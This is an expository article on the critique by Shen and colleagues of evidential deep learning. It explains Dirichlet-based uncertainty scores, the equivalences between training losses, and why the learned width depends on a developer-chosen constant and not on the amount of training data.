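# Does evidential deep learning measure model uncertainty? The critique by Shen et al.

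## What are model uncertainty and evidential deep learning?

Evidential deep learning is a family of methods for training a single neural network to output a probability distribution over its possible predictions. The width of this distribution is meant to show how much the network still has to learn about an input. In *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* (2024), Shen, Ryu and colleagues argue that it does not, because the common training losses push the width toward a value that the training settings fix in advance, regardless of the amount of data. This matters if, for example, a hospital sends a scan to a radiologist whenever the distribution is wide, because the width then needs to reflect how many similar scans the network has learned from.

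Most of the debate concerns classification, where a network receives an input x, such as an image, and returns a probability for each of C classes. These probabilities can be badly overconfident. Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir (2018), in *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty*, gave a small image classifier a handwritten digit 1 and rotated the image step by step. The classifier labelled the digit a 2 between 60 and 100 degrees and a 5 between 110 and 130 degrees, both with high probability. Their evidential network gave the same images lower class probabilities and a higher uncertainty score from about 50 degrees onwards. Running it takes roughly as much computation as running one ordinary network, which is much of its appeal. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Evidential Deep Learning and Its Applications*, contrast it with older methods,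 whose computing demands they believe impede industrial use.

### Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the outcome itself, so more data cannot reduce it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, and more data should reduce it. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) illustrates the difference with the example of guessing whether a fair coin will land heads or tails, and whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. A person who speaks no Swahili would give even odds both times, but more information, such as a dictionary, can remove only the doubt about the word.

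A standard classifier would return the probabilities (0.5, 0.5) in both cases. This hardly matters if the user must act immediately on the best guess, but it does matter if the user can decline to answer or pay for more data, because labelling another thousand images helps only where the uncertainty is epistemic.

The line between the two kinds of uncertainty depends on the set-up. Two classes may overlap when the classifier is given one measurement but separate cleanly when it is given two, so a second measurement can remove doubt that looked irreducible. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, therefore treat the split as a modelling convention that depends on the chosen features and class of models. When both are fixed, the two kinds can still be told apart clearly enough, because epistemic uncertainty should shrink as the training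 set grows.

Hüllermeier and Waegeman use "model uncertainty" only for uncertainty about which type of model to fit. In the literature on evidential networks, it usually means uncertainty about which network weights are right given the data, and that is the meaning here.

### Averaging over models

The Bayesian approach gives this doubt a mathematical form. Write ψ for the weights of a network and D for the training data. Before seeing any data, the analyst chooses a prior distribution p(ψ) over weight settings. Bayes' rule then combines the prior with the likelihood p(D|ψ), the probability of the observed labels under those weights, to give the posterior distribution

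p(ψ|D) = p(D|ψ) p(ψ) / p(D).

The posterior concentrates on weight settings that explain the data well, and there may be many of them. To predict the label y of a new input, the Bayesian averages the predictions of all these networks, each weighted by its posterior probability:

p(y|x,D) = ∫ p(y|x,ψ) p(ψ|D) dψ.

Epistemic uncertainty appears as disagreement among the networks in this average. Suppose the average is over two equally weighted networks and there are two classes. If both networks return (0.5, 0.5), there is no disagreement, and the uncertainty is aleatoric. If one returns (0.9, 0.1) and the other (0.1, 0.9), the average is again (0.5, 0.5), but the networks give high probability to different classes, and there isn't enough data to determine which is right.

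The entropy H of a probability vector is the negative of the sum of each probability times its logarithm. It is zero when one outcome is certain and largest when all outcomes are equally likely. The usual epistemic score is mutual information, which is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the predictions. With natural logarithms, the score is 0.693 − 0.693 = 0 for the two networks that agree and 0.693 − 0.325 = 0.368 for the two that disagree. As data accumulate, fewer weight settings remain plausible, so their predictions become more similar and the score falls.

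The denominator p(D) is an integral over every possible setting of the weights, which often number in the millions, and nobody can compute it exactly for a network of realistic size. Practitioners therefore draw a limited number of networks from an approximation to the posterior and average their outputs. Each extra network adds a forward pass, one run of the input through the network, to every prediction. Training can also require more computation. Gillis and Trappenberg note that one standard approximation, which learns a mean and a variance for each weight, doubles the number of parameters.

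Three procedures that need less computation are common. An ensemble is a set of networks that start training from different random weights and so end at different solutions. Dropout sampling runs the same network many times, each time with a random subset of its units switched off. The bootstrap trains several networks, each on a different random sample of the training data. Shen and colleagues treat each procedure as a way of choosing p(ψ|D), although none applies Bayes' rule directly. All three still require several networks or forward passes.

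### The Dirichlet distribution

Every network in such a collection returns a vector of class probabilities, π = (π_1, …, π_C). With three classes, π is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty in one class and whose centre represents equal probabilities for all three. Fifty networks give fifty points. Evidential methods replace these points with a smooth density over the triangle, which is a probability distribution over probability vectors. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022) call this a second-order distribution, and Shen and colleagues call it a meta distribution.

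The usual choice is the Dirichlet distribution. It has one positive parameter α_c per class, and its density is

Dir(π; α) = [Γ(S) / ∏ Γ(α_c)] · ∏ π_c^(α_c − 1), with S = α_1 + … + α_C,

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to non-integers. The mean probability of class c is α_c/S. The sum S, the total evidence, governs the width: for a given mean, a larger S packs the density more tightly around it.

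For example, with three classes, Dir(1,1,1) is flat over the triangle, so near-certainty in the first class is as plausible as equal probabilities for all three. Dir(10,10,10) has the same mean, one third for each class, but peaks at the centre, with each probability typically within about eight percentage points of a third. It describes a firm belief that the classes are about equally likely. Dir(28,1,1) is concentrated near the first corner, with a mean of about 0.93 for the first class, and describes a firm belief that this class is nearly certain.

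The parameters can be read as counts. If we start from Dir(1,1,1) and observe labels that all come from the same unknown π, Bayes' rule adds the number of labels in each class to the matching parameter. Twenty-seven labels of the first class lead to Dir(28,1,1), and nine of each class lead to Dir(10,10,10). In this setting S equals C plus the number of observations, so the distribution narrows as data arrive. A network that outputs Dirichlet parameters for an image has not counted labels, so its parameters are pseudo-counts. Whether they behave like real counts depends on the training.

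### How one network outputs a distribution

An ordinary classifier computes C unrestricted numbers, z_1 to z_C, called logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. An evidential network keeps the same architecture but converts the logits into positive Dirichlet parameters α(x), for instance by setting α_c(x) = exp(z_c). One forward pass gives the whole second-order distribution at x. Its mean, α_c(x)/S(x), is the class prediction, and with the exponential rule it equals the softmax output.

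Adding the same positive constant to every logit multiplies all the Dirichlet parameters by a common factor, which leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged but makes the distribution narrower. The standard loss for classifiers depends only on the predicted probabilities, so it does not determine S(x). Each evidential method therefore needs another way to set the width, usually through the training loss.

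The first methods date from 2018. In *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks*, Malinin and Gales (2018) trained a network to output a sharp Dirichlet distribution on ordinary training inputs and a flat one on a second set of inputs chosen to be unlike them. Sensoy and colleagues, who gave evidential deep learning its name, trained without the second set. Their terms come from subjective logic, which divides one unit of belief among the possible answers and reserves a share for "I do not know". Their network outputs a non-negative amount of evidence for each class, and adding one to each amount gives the Dirichlet parameters α. Suppose there are ten classes, and the network outputs 40 units of evidence for the first and none for the others. The parameters are then (41, 1, …, 1), which sum to 50. The first class has probability 41/50, or 0.82, and the uncommitted share of belief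 is 10/50, or 0.2.

Two years later, Charpentier, Zügner and Günnemann (2020), in *Posterior Network*, tried to base the pseudo-counts on actual counts of training examples. Their method compresses each input into a short vector and estimates, for each class, how densely the training examples lie around that vector. It multiplies this density by the number of training examples in the class and adds one to obtain α. Far from all training data, the density should fall towards zero, making the distribution nearly flat.

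Evidential deep learning is still used. The software library *probly* (2026) includes a version of Sensoy and colleagues' method. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026) applies evidential learning to clicks on ranked results, but it treats the method as a heuristic and takes the criticism into account.

### Where model uncertainty drops out

Malinin and Gales also supplied the formula around which much of the dispute turns. They inserted the second-order distribution into the Bayesian average, which gives

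p(y|x,D) = ∫∫ p(ψ|D) p(π|x,ψ) p(y|π) dπ dψ.

Each factor represents a different kind of uncertainty. The last, p(y|π), is π_y, the chance of label y once the class probabilities are known, and it represents the aleatoric uncertainty. The factor p(π|x,ψ) is the second-order distribution that a network with fixed weights ψ outputs at x. Its spread is the distributional uncertainty. Malinin and Gales intended this to capture a mismatch between the test input and the training data. The posterior p(ψ|D) represents the model uncertainty.

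Integrating over π first recovers the ordinary Bayesian average described earlier. Integrating over ψ first gives p(π|x,D), the second-order distribution obtained by averaging over all plausible networks, weighted by their posterior probability. Ideally, a single network would output this distribution, but it is as hard to compute as the posterior over ψ.

Evidential methods avoid the computation by putting all the posterior probability on one fitted setting of the weights, ψ*. The formula shrinks to

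p(y|x,D) ≈ ∫ p(y|π) p(π|x,ψ*) dπ = α_y(x)/S(x).

Malinin and Gales presented this step as a simplification, assuming that a single fitted network suffices given enough data and suitable regularisation. Even Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), who defend a Bayesian reading of the method in *Generalized Evidential Deep Learning*, agree that the formula no longer represents uncertainty about the weights explicitly. It can express ignorance only through the spread of one network's output.

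Whether to call that spread "epistemic" is partly a matter of vocabulary. Malinin and Gales distinguished distributional uncertainty from epistemic uncertainty, by which they meant uncertainty about the weights. Sensoy and colleagues called their score epistemic, and Shen and colleagues class distributional uncertainty as a kind of epistemic uncertainty. This last classification has a testable implication, because epistemic uncertainty should shrink as data accumulate.

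A small demonstration shows why the substitute looked attractive. In *Prior and Posterior Networks*, Ulmer, Hardmeier and Frellsen (2021) trained an ensemble of 50 networks, a dropout network with 50 samples and one evidential network to tell three species of iris apart by their petals. For a flower in the region where two species overlap, the evidential network put its density between those two species. For a flower whose measurements were far from all the training examples, its density was almost uniform over the triangle, whereas the ensemble and the dropout samples still favoured two of the species. However, the flowers were few and hand-picked, and Ulmer and colleagues warn that ordinary training does nothing to make a Dirichlet network behave in this ideal way.

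### The scores

Users rarely inspect a distribution over a triangle, so the methods condense it into single numbers. The aleatoric score is the expected entropy, the average of H over probability vectors drawn from the distribution. For a Dirichlet distribution it has an exact formula, where dg stands for the digamma function, the derivative of the logarithm of Γ:

E[H] = Σ (α_c/S) · [dg(S + 1) − dg(α_c + 1)].

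Three scores measure the spread. The mutual information measure works as it did for the two networks above, with draws of π in place of networks:

I = H(α/S) − E[H].

It states how much one would learn about π, on average, from seeing the label. Differential entropy extends entropy to continuous densities:

h = −∫ p(π|x,ψ) log p(π|x,ψ) dπ.

The differential entropy of the Dirichlet distribution is largest when the distribution is flat. It is often negative, which has no special significance. The simplest score is C/S(x), which Sensoy and colleagues introduced and which is often called vacuity. It equals 1 when the network outputs no evidence and falls towards 0 as the evidence grows. The entropy of the mean prediction, H(α/S), measures total uncertainty without separating its sources.

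For the three example distributions the scores come out as follows, with natural logarithms throughout.

| Distribution | Total entropy | Expected entropy (aleatoric) | Mutual information | Differential entropy | C/S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dir(1,1,1) | 1.10 | 0.83 | 0.265 | −0.69 | 1.0 |
| Dir(10,10,10) | 1.10 | 1.07 | 0.033 | −2.27 | 0.1 |
| Dir(28,1,1) | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.028 | −4.80 | 0.1 |

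Unlike total entropy, all three measures of spread distinguish the flat distribution from the one with a hump at the centre. The three measures are also closely related. Liu and colleagues show that for large S the mutual information is approximately (C − 1)/(2S), so for a fixed C it is inversely proportional to S. For Dir(10,10,10) the approximation gives 0.033, which matches the exact value to three decimals. In practice, a claim about evidential epistemic uncertainty is therefore largely a claim about S(x).

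In the aleatoric column, the first two distributions have different expected entropies even though they predict the same class probabilities. This is because points scattered over the whole triangle are on average more lopsided than points near its centre. The aleatoric score therefore depends on the total evidence as well as on the predicted probabilities.

### The tasks that test the scores

Real data sets do not come with a correct value of epistemic uncertainty, so researchers mostly judge the scores by how useful they are. In out-of-distribution detection, the score should identify inputs unlike the training data. A typical test trains a network on CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs of animals and vehicles, then mixes its test images with photographs of house numbers and checks whether the house numbers receive higher scores. In selective classification, the system withholds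 its least certain predictions, so a good score is high when the prediction is wrong. Shen and colleagues use an epistemic score for the first task and total uncertainty for the second, since errors can come from noise in the data as well as from epistemic uncertainty.

Papers commonly report the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, for both tasks. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive case, here a foreign input or a wrong prediction, gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. An AUROC of 50% is no better than chance, and 100% means the scores separate the two groups perfectly.

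An experiment by Malinin and Gales shows how much the choice of uncertainty score can matter. They trained networks on handwritten digits and used them to detect characters from other alphabets. With clean images, the total entropy of an ordinary classifier reached an AUROC of 98.8%. When they added heavy noise to the images in both training and testing, the AUROC fell to 58.4%, because noisy digits now looked as uncertain as foreign characters. The AUROC for mutual information from dropout sampling fell from 99.3% to 79.1%, while that for the differential entropy of their evidential network stayed at 99.8%. The comparison favours the evidential network, because only that network was trained on foreign inputs.

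AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so multiplying every score by a hundred or adding a constant to all of them leaves it unchanged. A network can therefore separate unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones perfectly even if its epistemic score on the familiar ones is the same after a million training examples as after a thousand.

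## What does the training loss make an evidential network learn?

A single training label does not determine how wide the second-order distribution should be. Researchers have proposed several losses to set the width, with different justifications. Shen and colleagues proved that most of these losses have the same kind of minimum. At each input, the best output has a mean close to the true class probabilities and a width that depends on a constant the developer chooses before training.

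### Kullback–Leibler divergence

The proof rests on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another:

KL(p‖q) = ∫ p(π) log [p(π)/q(π)] dπ.

The KL divergence is zero when p and q are identical and positive otherwise, and its value depends on the order of p and q. For a fair coin, p = (0.5, 0.5), and a heavily biased one, q = (0.99, 0.01), KL(p‖q) is 1.61, because the fair coin often produces an outcome that has a probability of only 0.01 under q. KL(q‖p) is only 0.64, because both outcomes have a probability of 0.5 under p.

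In training, the KL divergence compares a target distribution with the network's output distribution. Forward KL, KL(target‖network), is large when the output has little density somewhere the target has a lot, so minimising it spreads the output over everything the target covers. Reverse KL, KL(network‖target), is large when the output has density where the target has almost none, so minimising it keeps the output inside the target's high-density region.

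### The losses

Write e_y for the vector with a 1 in position y and 0 elsewhere, and **1** for the vector of C ones. Prior Networks use an explicit target. For a training input with label y it is Dir(**1** + νe_y), so with three classes and ν = 100, an image with the first label has the target Dir(101, 1, 1). For the second set, the foreign inputs, the target is the flat Dir(**1**). The loss is

E[KL(Dir(**1** + νe_y) ‖ Dir(α(x)))] + γ E_foreign[KL(Dir(**1**) ‖ Dir(α(x)))],

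where γ sets the weight of the foreign inputs. This is the forward direction, which Malinin and Gales used in 2018 with slightly smoothed targets. A year later, Malinin and Gales (2019), in *Reverse KL-Divergence Training of Prior Networks*, swapped the two arguments of each divergence. They set ν by hand, to 100 or 1,000 in their image experiments.

Sensoy and colleagues started from the squared distance between the label vector e_y and a probability vector π drawn from the network's Dirichlet distribution. With m_c = α_c/S for the mean probability of class c, the expected distance is

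Σ (e_{y,c} − m_c)² + Σ m_c(1 − m_c)/(S + 1).

The first sum is the prediction error, and the second is the variance of the Dirichlet distribution, which shrinks as the total evidence S grows. Both are therefore small when the network assigns a lot of evidence to the correct class. To limit evidence for wrong classes, the loss adds λ·KL(Dir(α̃)‖Dir(**1**)), where α̃ is α with the correct class's parameter reset to 1. The weight λ rises from 0 to 1 over the first ten passes through the data.

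Belief Matching, the method of Joo, Chung and Seo (2020), in *Being Bayesian about Categorical Probability*, takes its loss from variational inference, a technique that approximates a posterior distribution by minimising a divergence from it. The loss for one example is

E[−log π_y] + λ·KL(Dir(α(x)) ‖ Dir(α_0)).

The expectation over the network's Dirichlet distribution equals dg(S) − dg(α_y), where dg is the digamma function. It falls as the distribution concentrates near the corner for the correct class. The KL term pulls the distribution back towards a prior with parameters α_0, usually all ones.

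Standard variational inference would set λ to 1. One label would then add a single count to a prior of C counts, and the prior would dominate. Joo and colleagues could have chosen a much weaker prior, but the gradients become very large when the Dirichlet parameters are close to zero, so they kept the flat prior and reduced λ.

Posterior Networks use the uncertain cross-entropy loss,

E[−log π_y] − λ·h(Dir(α(x))),

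where h is the differential entropy. The entropy term favours wide distributions. Charpentier and colleagues set λ to 0.00001 and reported that the results were fairly insensitive to it. Natural Posterior Networks, a 2022 successor from the same group, use this loss too and extend it to numerical and count outcomes.

Sensoy and colleagues also tried the expectation E[−log π_y], which appears in the last two losses. They chose the squared error instead because the logarithmic loss produced excessively high evidence and was less stable in their experiments.

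### One target for each label

With a flat prior, the Belief Matching and Posterior Network losses differ only by a constant. The flat Dirichlet density has the same value, (C − 1)!, everywhere. Inserting it into the definition of the divergence gives

KL(Dir(α)‖Dir(**1**)) = −h(Dir(α)) − log (C − 1)!.

The last term does not involve the network's weights, so it has no effect on training. Charpentier and colleagues had noted this equivalence themselves.

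Connecting these losses to Prior Networks takes one more step. Multiply the Belief Matching loss by ν = 1/λ and collect everything under one expectation, with q as shorthand for the network's density Dir(π; α(x)):

ν·E[−log π_y] + KL(q‖Dir(α_0)) = E[log q(π) − log(Dir(π; α_0)·π_y^ν)].

A Dirichlet density is a product of powers of the class probabilities. Multiplying it by π_y^ν raises the exponent of π_y by ν, which yields another Dirichlet density once it has been rescaled to integrate to one. The right-hand side is therefore

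KL(q ‖ Dir(α_0 + νe_y)) + constant.

With a flat prior, this loss is the reverse-KL Prior Network loss without the foreign inputs. It adds 1/λ to the parameter of the observed class, where Bayes' rule would add 1. A single label therefore counts as a hundred identical observations at λ = 0.01, and as ten thousand at λ = 0.0001, the default in the experiments of Shen et al.

The same manipulation works for the squared error if the KL penalty applies to all of α and λ stays fixed. The target density is then proportional to Dir(π; α_0)·exp(−‖π − e_y‖²/λ). With a flat prior, this is a Gaussian centred on the corner for class y and cut off at the edges of the triangle.

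These equivalences are Theorem 4.1 of Shen and colleagues. They leave a short list of real differences between the methods:

| Method | Target for label y | Direction of KL | Foreign inputs in training | Source of α(x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior Networks, 2018 | Dir(**1** + νe_y) | forward | yes | network output |
| Prior Networks, 2019 | Dir(**1** + νe_y) | reverse | yes | network output |
| Squared error, full penalty | bump at corner y | reverse | no | network output |
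| Belief Matching | Dir(α_0 + νe_y) | reverse | no | network output |
| Posterior Networks | Dir(**1** + νe_y) | reverse | no | one density per class |
| Natural Posterior Networks, for classes | Dir(**1** + νe_y) | reverse | no | one density for all inputs |

Ulmer and colleagues had divided the field into prior networks and posterior networks. Judging by the table, that division puts methods with the same in-distribution loss into different groups.

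### Averaging over the labels

So far, each target depends on one observed label. Similar inputs can have different labels, but a network has only one output per input, so that output must be a compromise between the different targets. Theorem 5.1 of Shen and colleagues identifies this compromise.

Fix an input x with true class probabilities η = (η_1, …, η_C), and write t_y for the target density Dir(α_0 + νe_y). Averaged over the labels that x can have, the reverse-KL loss is

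Σ η_y KL(q‖t_y) = E[log q(π) − Σ η_y log t_y(π)].

The sum of weighted logarithms is the logarithm of a product, ∏ t_y(π)^{η_y}, which is the weighted geometric mean of the targets. It does not integrate to one. Dividing it by its integral Z gives a proper density p*, and the loss becomes

KL(q‖p*) − log Z.

Only the divergence depends on the network, and it reaches its minimum of zero when q = p*. To find p*, look at the exponents. In log t_y, the coefficient of log π_c is α_{0,c} − 1, plus ν if c = y. Averaging over y turns that ν into νη_c. Therefore

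p*(π|x) = Dir(π; α_0 + νη(x)).

For example, let η = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), λ = 0.01 and the prior be flat. The targets for the three labels are Dir(101, 1, 1), Dir(1, 101, 1) and Dir(1, 1, 101), and the compromise is Dir(71, 21, 11). Its mean is (0.69, 0.20, 0.11), close to η. Its total evidence is 103, the same as for each single-label target, so the averaging moves the centre of the distribution without changing the total evidence. With λ = 0.0001, the compromise would be Dir(7001, 2001, 1001), which has almost the same mean but total evidence of 10,003.

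The formula does not include N, the size of the training set. On their conference poster, Shen and colleagues call the result a "made-up target". That is fair for the width, which comes from λ and the prior, but the mean carries information from the data.

Malinin and Gales had already derived the geometric mean for Prior Networks in 2019, and regarded it as an advantage because the target has a single peak in the right place. Shen and colleagues added the link to the other losses and a general formula,

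p*(π|x) ∝ p(π)·exp(ν E[log p(y|π)]),

where p(π) is the prior and the expectation is over the labels at x. The formula also covers regression methods that use the same kind of loss. For the squared error with a flat prior and full penalty, it gives a bump proportional to exp(−‖π − η‖²/λ), now centred on η. A Dirichlet distribution cannot match this shape exactly, so the network learns the nearest one.

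### Why the amount of data disappears

The loss ignores the number of observations, even though it comes from Bayesian inference. Joo and colleagues begin with the correct posterior for a given input x, Dir(α_0 + c(x)), where c(x) counts how often each label occurs with exactly that input. If an image appeared ten times, with seven labels of the first class, two of the second and one of the third, the posterior under a flat prior would be Dir(8, 3, 2). If it appeared a thousand times with labels in the same proportions, the posterior would be Dir(701, 201, 101).

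The training loss gives a different result because it adds the KL penalty for every example. Ten copies of the image add ten label terms and ten penalties, and a thousand copies add a thousand of each, so the relative weight of the labels and the prior stays the same. At λ = 1, the minimum is Dir(1.7, 1.2, 1.1) in both cases. The loss would have to count the prior once for each distinct input, however many labels that input had, to recover the correct posterior.

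Most training images are unique, as Joo and colleagues point out, so c(x) usually contains a single count. Knowledge about an image must then come from similar images, which the formula Dir(α_0 + c(x)) does not count. Posterior Networks approximate that count by multiplying an estimated density by the number of training examples, but their loss still has the target Dir(**1** + νη(x)). With λ = 0.00001 and ten classes, as in CIFAR-10, the target's total evidence is 100,010, although the data set has only 50,000 training images.

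Charpentier and colleagues call N a "certainty budget" because the densities integrate to one, so the pseudo-counts integrate to N. The budget limits the total evidence over the compressed space but not the evidence at a single point, since a density can be far greater than one. A flexible network can therefore approach the target by packing the training examples of each class into a smaller region.

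### What forward KL does instead

In the forward direction, averaging over labels gives

Σ η_y KL(t_y‖q) = KL(Σ η_y t_y ‖ q) + constant.

The target is now a mixture, the ordinary weighted average of the densities. In the example it has three peaks, with 70% of its mass near the first corner, 20% near the second and 10% near the third. The single Dirichlet distribution that best fits all three is roughly Dir(0.40, 0.21, 0.19), whose total evidence is 0.8 instead of 103. Parameters below 1 push the density towards the edges and corners of the triangle. The predicted probability of the first class also drops, from the true 70% to about 51%.

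Malinin and Gales saw both effects. When they trained a network with forward KL on artificial data with three overlapping classes, mutual information was higher where the classes overlapped than outside the training data, the reverse of what they intended. On CIFAR-10, the forward-KL network misclassified 14.7% of test images, compared with 7.5% for reverse KL and 8.0% for an ordinary network. These runs used no auxiliary loss, whereas practitioners usually add ordinary cross-entropy to forward KL to restore accuracy.

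Forward-KL Prior Networks thus belong to the common family of Theorem 4.1, but Theorem 5.1 does not cover them. Their target still depends only on η(x) and ν, so it does not change with the amount of data.

### The conditions of the theorem

Theorem 5.1 describes the best possible output under three ideal conditions: the loss is an average over the whole population of inputs and labels, the network can output any α at any input, and training reaches the global minimum. None of these conditions holds exactly in practice.

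Training on a finite data set changes the mean of the target distribution at the training inputs but not its total evidence, because the same derivation applies with the observed label frequencies in place of η(x). If an image occurs once, with label y, a network that memorises it reaches Dir(α_0 + νe_y). This distribution is overconfident about the class, but with a flat prior its total evidence is still C + ν. At a new input, the output depends on how the network generalises, which the theorem does not cover.

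The global minimum is a more demanding condition. With ten classes, λ = 0.0001 and an image whose label is certain, a flat output has a Belief Matching loss of 2.83. If the network places all its evidence on the correct class and S reaches 1,000, the loss is 0.013. Raising S to its target of 10,010 lowers the loss only to 0.007. Training that stops early, as in the experiments of Shen and colleagues, can therefore end well short of the target with a loss only slightly above the minimum. The actual total evidence may then depend on the network's architecture, the learning rate and the number of training steps, which can vary with the size of the data set. The theorem shows that nothing in the loss would make the width track N correctly, but it does not guarantee that the measured width will be the same for every N.

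The theorem also doesn't cover inputs that never occur in training, because they contribute nothing to the loss. Prior Networks cover some of these by training on foreign inputs as well. Where the foreign inputs overlap with the ordinary training data, the reverse-KL target is Dir(**1** + wνη(x)), where w is the ordinary data's share of the total weight at x. The total evidence then falls smoothly from C + ν to C as foreign inputs become more common. The width therefore does carry information about the inputs, but it reflects the proportion of ordinary to foreign examples and would stay the same if both sets doubled in size.

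### Losses that the theorem does not cover

The original loss of Sensoy and colleagues is a partial exception because its penalty leaves out the evidence for the correct class. If an input always has the first label, the output (a, 1, …, 1) incurs no penalty for any value of a, and the squared error keeps falling as a grows. The loss therefore has no finite target, and the ideal output is complete certainty. If the input's label varies, every class is sometimes wrong, so the penalty limits all the parameters.

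The omission makes a large difference at the weight of 1 that Sensoy and colleagues use after the tenth pass. With the full penalty, the target density at the correct corner would be only about seven times that at the other corners, so even a perfectly clear image would get a very wide distribution. The theorem's version of this loss is therefore an idealisation, and its numerical targets should not be applied to networks trained with the original loss.

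Another exception is a 2023 variant by Deng and colleagues, which weights the squared error by the Fisher information of the network's own Dirichlet output. Fisher information measures how sharply a distribution responds to changes in its parameters. With this weighting, the normalising term Z depends on the network's parameters, so the proof can no longer discard it as a constant. Shen and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that the method still fits some arbitrary target. The theorem also doesn't cover deep evidential regression, which predicts a number instead of a class and has a different loss.

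A simpler argument covers many of these cases. Suppose a loss ℓ compares one output α with one label y, and training minimises its average. At input x, an ideally flexible network then minimises

Σ η_y(x) ℓ(α, y).

This expression contains the class probabilities and any constants the developer put into ℓ, but not N. The minimum may have a different shape from Dir(α_0 + νη(x)), or may lie at infinity, but it can depend on the amount of data only if the developer makes ℓ depend on it. The argument applies to the masked penalty of Sensoy and colleagues and to the Fisher-information loss.

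It also helps in judging newer variants. R-EDL, from 2023, treats the strength of the prior as a tunable setting, which changes α_0 in the target. The 2026 method of Liu and colleagues restores the full KL penalty and so returns to the family in Theorem 4.1. It makes two changes. The prior strength moves from C towards a chosen constant as the network's evidence grows, and ν follows the schedule

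ν_t = constant / (total evidence accumulated up to epoch t),

where an epoch is one pass through the data. As training goes on, ν falls and the target becomes wider. The schedule responds to how much evidence the network has output during training, and the number of training examples does not appear in it. The target moves, but it does not move in response to what the data reveal.

The flexible evidential network of Yoon and Kim (2025), in *Uncertainty Estimation by Flexible Evidential Deep Learning*, is a harder case. It replaces the Dirichlet distribution with a mixture of C Dirichlet distributions,

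Σ p_k Dir(α + τe_k),

where the network outputs the weights p_k and the number τ along with α. The mixture can have several peaks, for instance one near "7" and one near "9" for an ambiguous digit. The loss is the expected squared error plus ‖e_y − p‖², with no KL penalty and no λ. Theorem 5.1 therefore does not apply directly, and the experimental results look encouraging. Yoon and Kim trained on between 500 and 50,000 CIFAR-10 images and found that the average epistemic score on a fixed test set fell steadily as the training set grew. The score of the standard evidential network followed no consistent trend.

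The loss does not explain this decline. Averaged over labels, the expected squared error equals E‖π − η(x)‖² plus a constant, which is smallest when all the probability is at η(x). The ideal output therefore has zero width for any amount of data, as it would if λ were zero in the older losses. In practice, the width stays above zero because of incomplete training and spectral normalisation, which limits how much the network's layers can amplify their inputs. The effect of both may well vary with training set size.

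The choice of score may also contribute. Yoon and Kim measure epistemic uncertainty by the variance of π, which contains the factors m_c(1 − m_c) and p_k(1 − p_k). Both shrink as predictions approach 0 or 1, so the score can fall because the network becomes more confident about the class, even if α and τ keep the same total. Plotting that total against the size of the training set would help distinguish the two explanations. Yoon and Kim list the reliance on external regularisation as a limitation and call for a training objective that is stable without it.

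## Do the epistemic and aleatoric measures behave as their names require?

An epistemic score should fall as training data accumulate and approach zero when the data are unlimited. An aleatoric score should settle at the level of randomness in the labels, whatever settings the developer chose. Bengs and colleagues require two things of an epistemic measure. The expected uncertainty must never rise when one observation is added to the sample, and it must fall at least once as the sample grows. The second-order distribution must also converge on the true class probabilities as the sample grows without limit.

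The target distribution of Theorem 5.1 fails the second condition for every fixed λ above zero, and its aleatoric score depends on λ. How much this matters in practice depends on how large the errors are.

### A coin with known odds

Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.7. Predicting its tosses is a classification problem with two classes and a single, repeated input. Bengs and colleagues also use coin tossing, and they explain that it is relevant to classification because decision trees and nearest-neighbour methods treat the class probabilities as constant within a small region of inputs. Learning within such a region is therefore like learning a coin's probability of heads from its tosses.

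With two classes, the Dirichlet distribution is called a Beta distribution. In Beta(a, b), a is the parameter for heads and b the parameter for tails, and the flat prior is Beta(1, 1). If 70% of N flips land heads, Bayes' rule gives the posterior

Beta(1 + 0.7N, 1 + 0.3N).

The evidential loss has its minimum at

Beta(1 + 0.7/λ, 1 + 0.3/λ).

The two expressions are the same except that 1/λ replaces N. The numbers in the following table do not appear in the papers, but they follow directly from the two formulas. The standard deviation is that of the heads probability.

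| Flips | Bayesian posterior | Standard deviation | Mutual information | Evidential optimum, λ = 0.1 | Standard deviation | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Beta(8, 4) | 0.131 | 0.040 | Beta(8, 4) | 0.131 | 0.040 |
| 100 | Beta(71, 31) | 0.045 | 0.005 | Beta(8, 4) | 0.131 | 0.040 |
| 1,000 | Beta(701, 301) | 0.014 | 0.0005 | Beta(8, 4) | 0.131 | 0.040 |

At λ = 0.1, the evidential optimum always looks like the result of ten flips, however many there were. It agrees with the posterior when there were ten flips, but after 1,000 flips its standard deviation is nine times the posterior's.

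Changing λ only moves the point of agreement, which is always at N = 1/λ. With λ = 0.0001, the optimum is correct at 10,000 flips. After ten flips, its standard deviation is 0.0046, about 29 times too small. At the small values of λ that developers prefer, the larger error is overconfidence when data are scarce, although the critique is often summarised as showing that uncertainty fails to vanish as data accumulate.

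### How λ changes both scores

The same coin shows how the aleatoric score behaves. Its heads probability is 0.7, so its true entropy is 0.611, again with natural logarithms. For any number of flips, the evidential optimum gives the following scores, rounded to three decimals.

| λ | Optimum | Total entropy | Expected entropy (aleatoric) | Mutual information (epistemic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Beta(1.7, 1.3) | 0.684 | 0.545 | 0.140 |
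| 0.1 | Beta(8, 4) | 0.637 | 0.597 | 0.040 |
| 0.01 | Beta(71, 31) | 0.614 | 0.609 | 0.005 |

Two errors partly cancel in the aleatoric column. The flat prior pulls the predicted heads probability towards one half, which raises the total entropy. The spread of the distribution then moves some of that entropy into the epistemic score. For this coin the second error is larger, so the aleatoric score is too low.

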